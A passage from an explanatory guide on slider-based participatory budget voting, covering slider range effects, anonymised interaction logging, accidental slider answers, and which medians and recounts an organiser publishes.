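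The slider's range should be tested separately before the vote. Markovits and Liu (2024), in *How do scale ceilings affect “compensation demand” survey responses?*, found that a slider's maximum value changed the distribution of answers as well as the share of people who chose the maximum. If the parks line ended at 150, the quarter of voters who want more would have to choose 150, and the median would remain 120. But the median could fall if the lower ceiling also made 120 seem high to other voters.

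For each item, the program should log the starting position (if there was one), the final amount, any button the voter pressed, and whether the voter clicked, dragged or typed. It should also log the device type and page version. SoSci Survey, for instance, replaces a slider with up to 11 selection fields if the participant has switched off JavaScript, which in effect gives that person a different ballot. The organiser should store the log without names, since detailed records could otherwise reveal how a person voted.

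People may touch a slider without meaning to answer. In one question, Simas told slider users to leave the handle at its starting point and text-box users to leave the box empty. Only 60% of slider users complied, compared with 90% of text-box users. Many of the slider users who did not comply had recorded a zero, possibly because they had touched the slider by accident and could not undo it. Counting those zeros as compliance raises the slider group's rate to 78%. The "clear" button is meant to let people undo such accidental answers.

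**Which recounts to publish.** Before voting opens, the organiser should announce which count is binding. Otherwise, someone who sees that one count gives 105 and another gives 120 could choose the budget by choosing the count. The simplest binding rule is the median of all deliberate answers, including votes to keep current spending but not blanks or "no opinion". Alongside it, the organiser should publish:

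1. The number of blanks, and the median if each blank counts as a vote for current spending.
2. The lowest and highest medians that the blanks could have produced. If a fifth of the parks voters leave the question blank and the other answers still run evenly from 60 to 180, these are 105 and 135. If only a twentieth do, they are about 117 and 123.
3. The medians for people who clicked, dragged and typed, and for each type of device. Voters choose these themselves, so a gap is a reason to investigate and not proof of bias.
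4. If the handles started at random, the medians for low and high starts, both with and without untouched sliders. A gap that disappears when the untouched sliders are left out points to skipping or snapping, while one that remains points to short drags.
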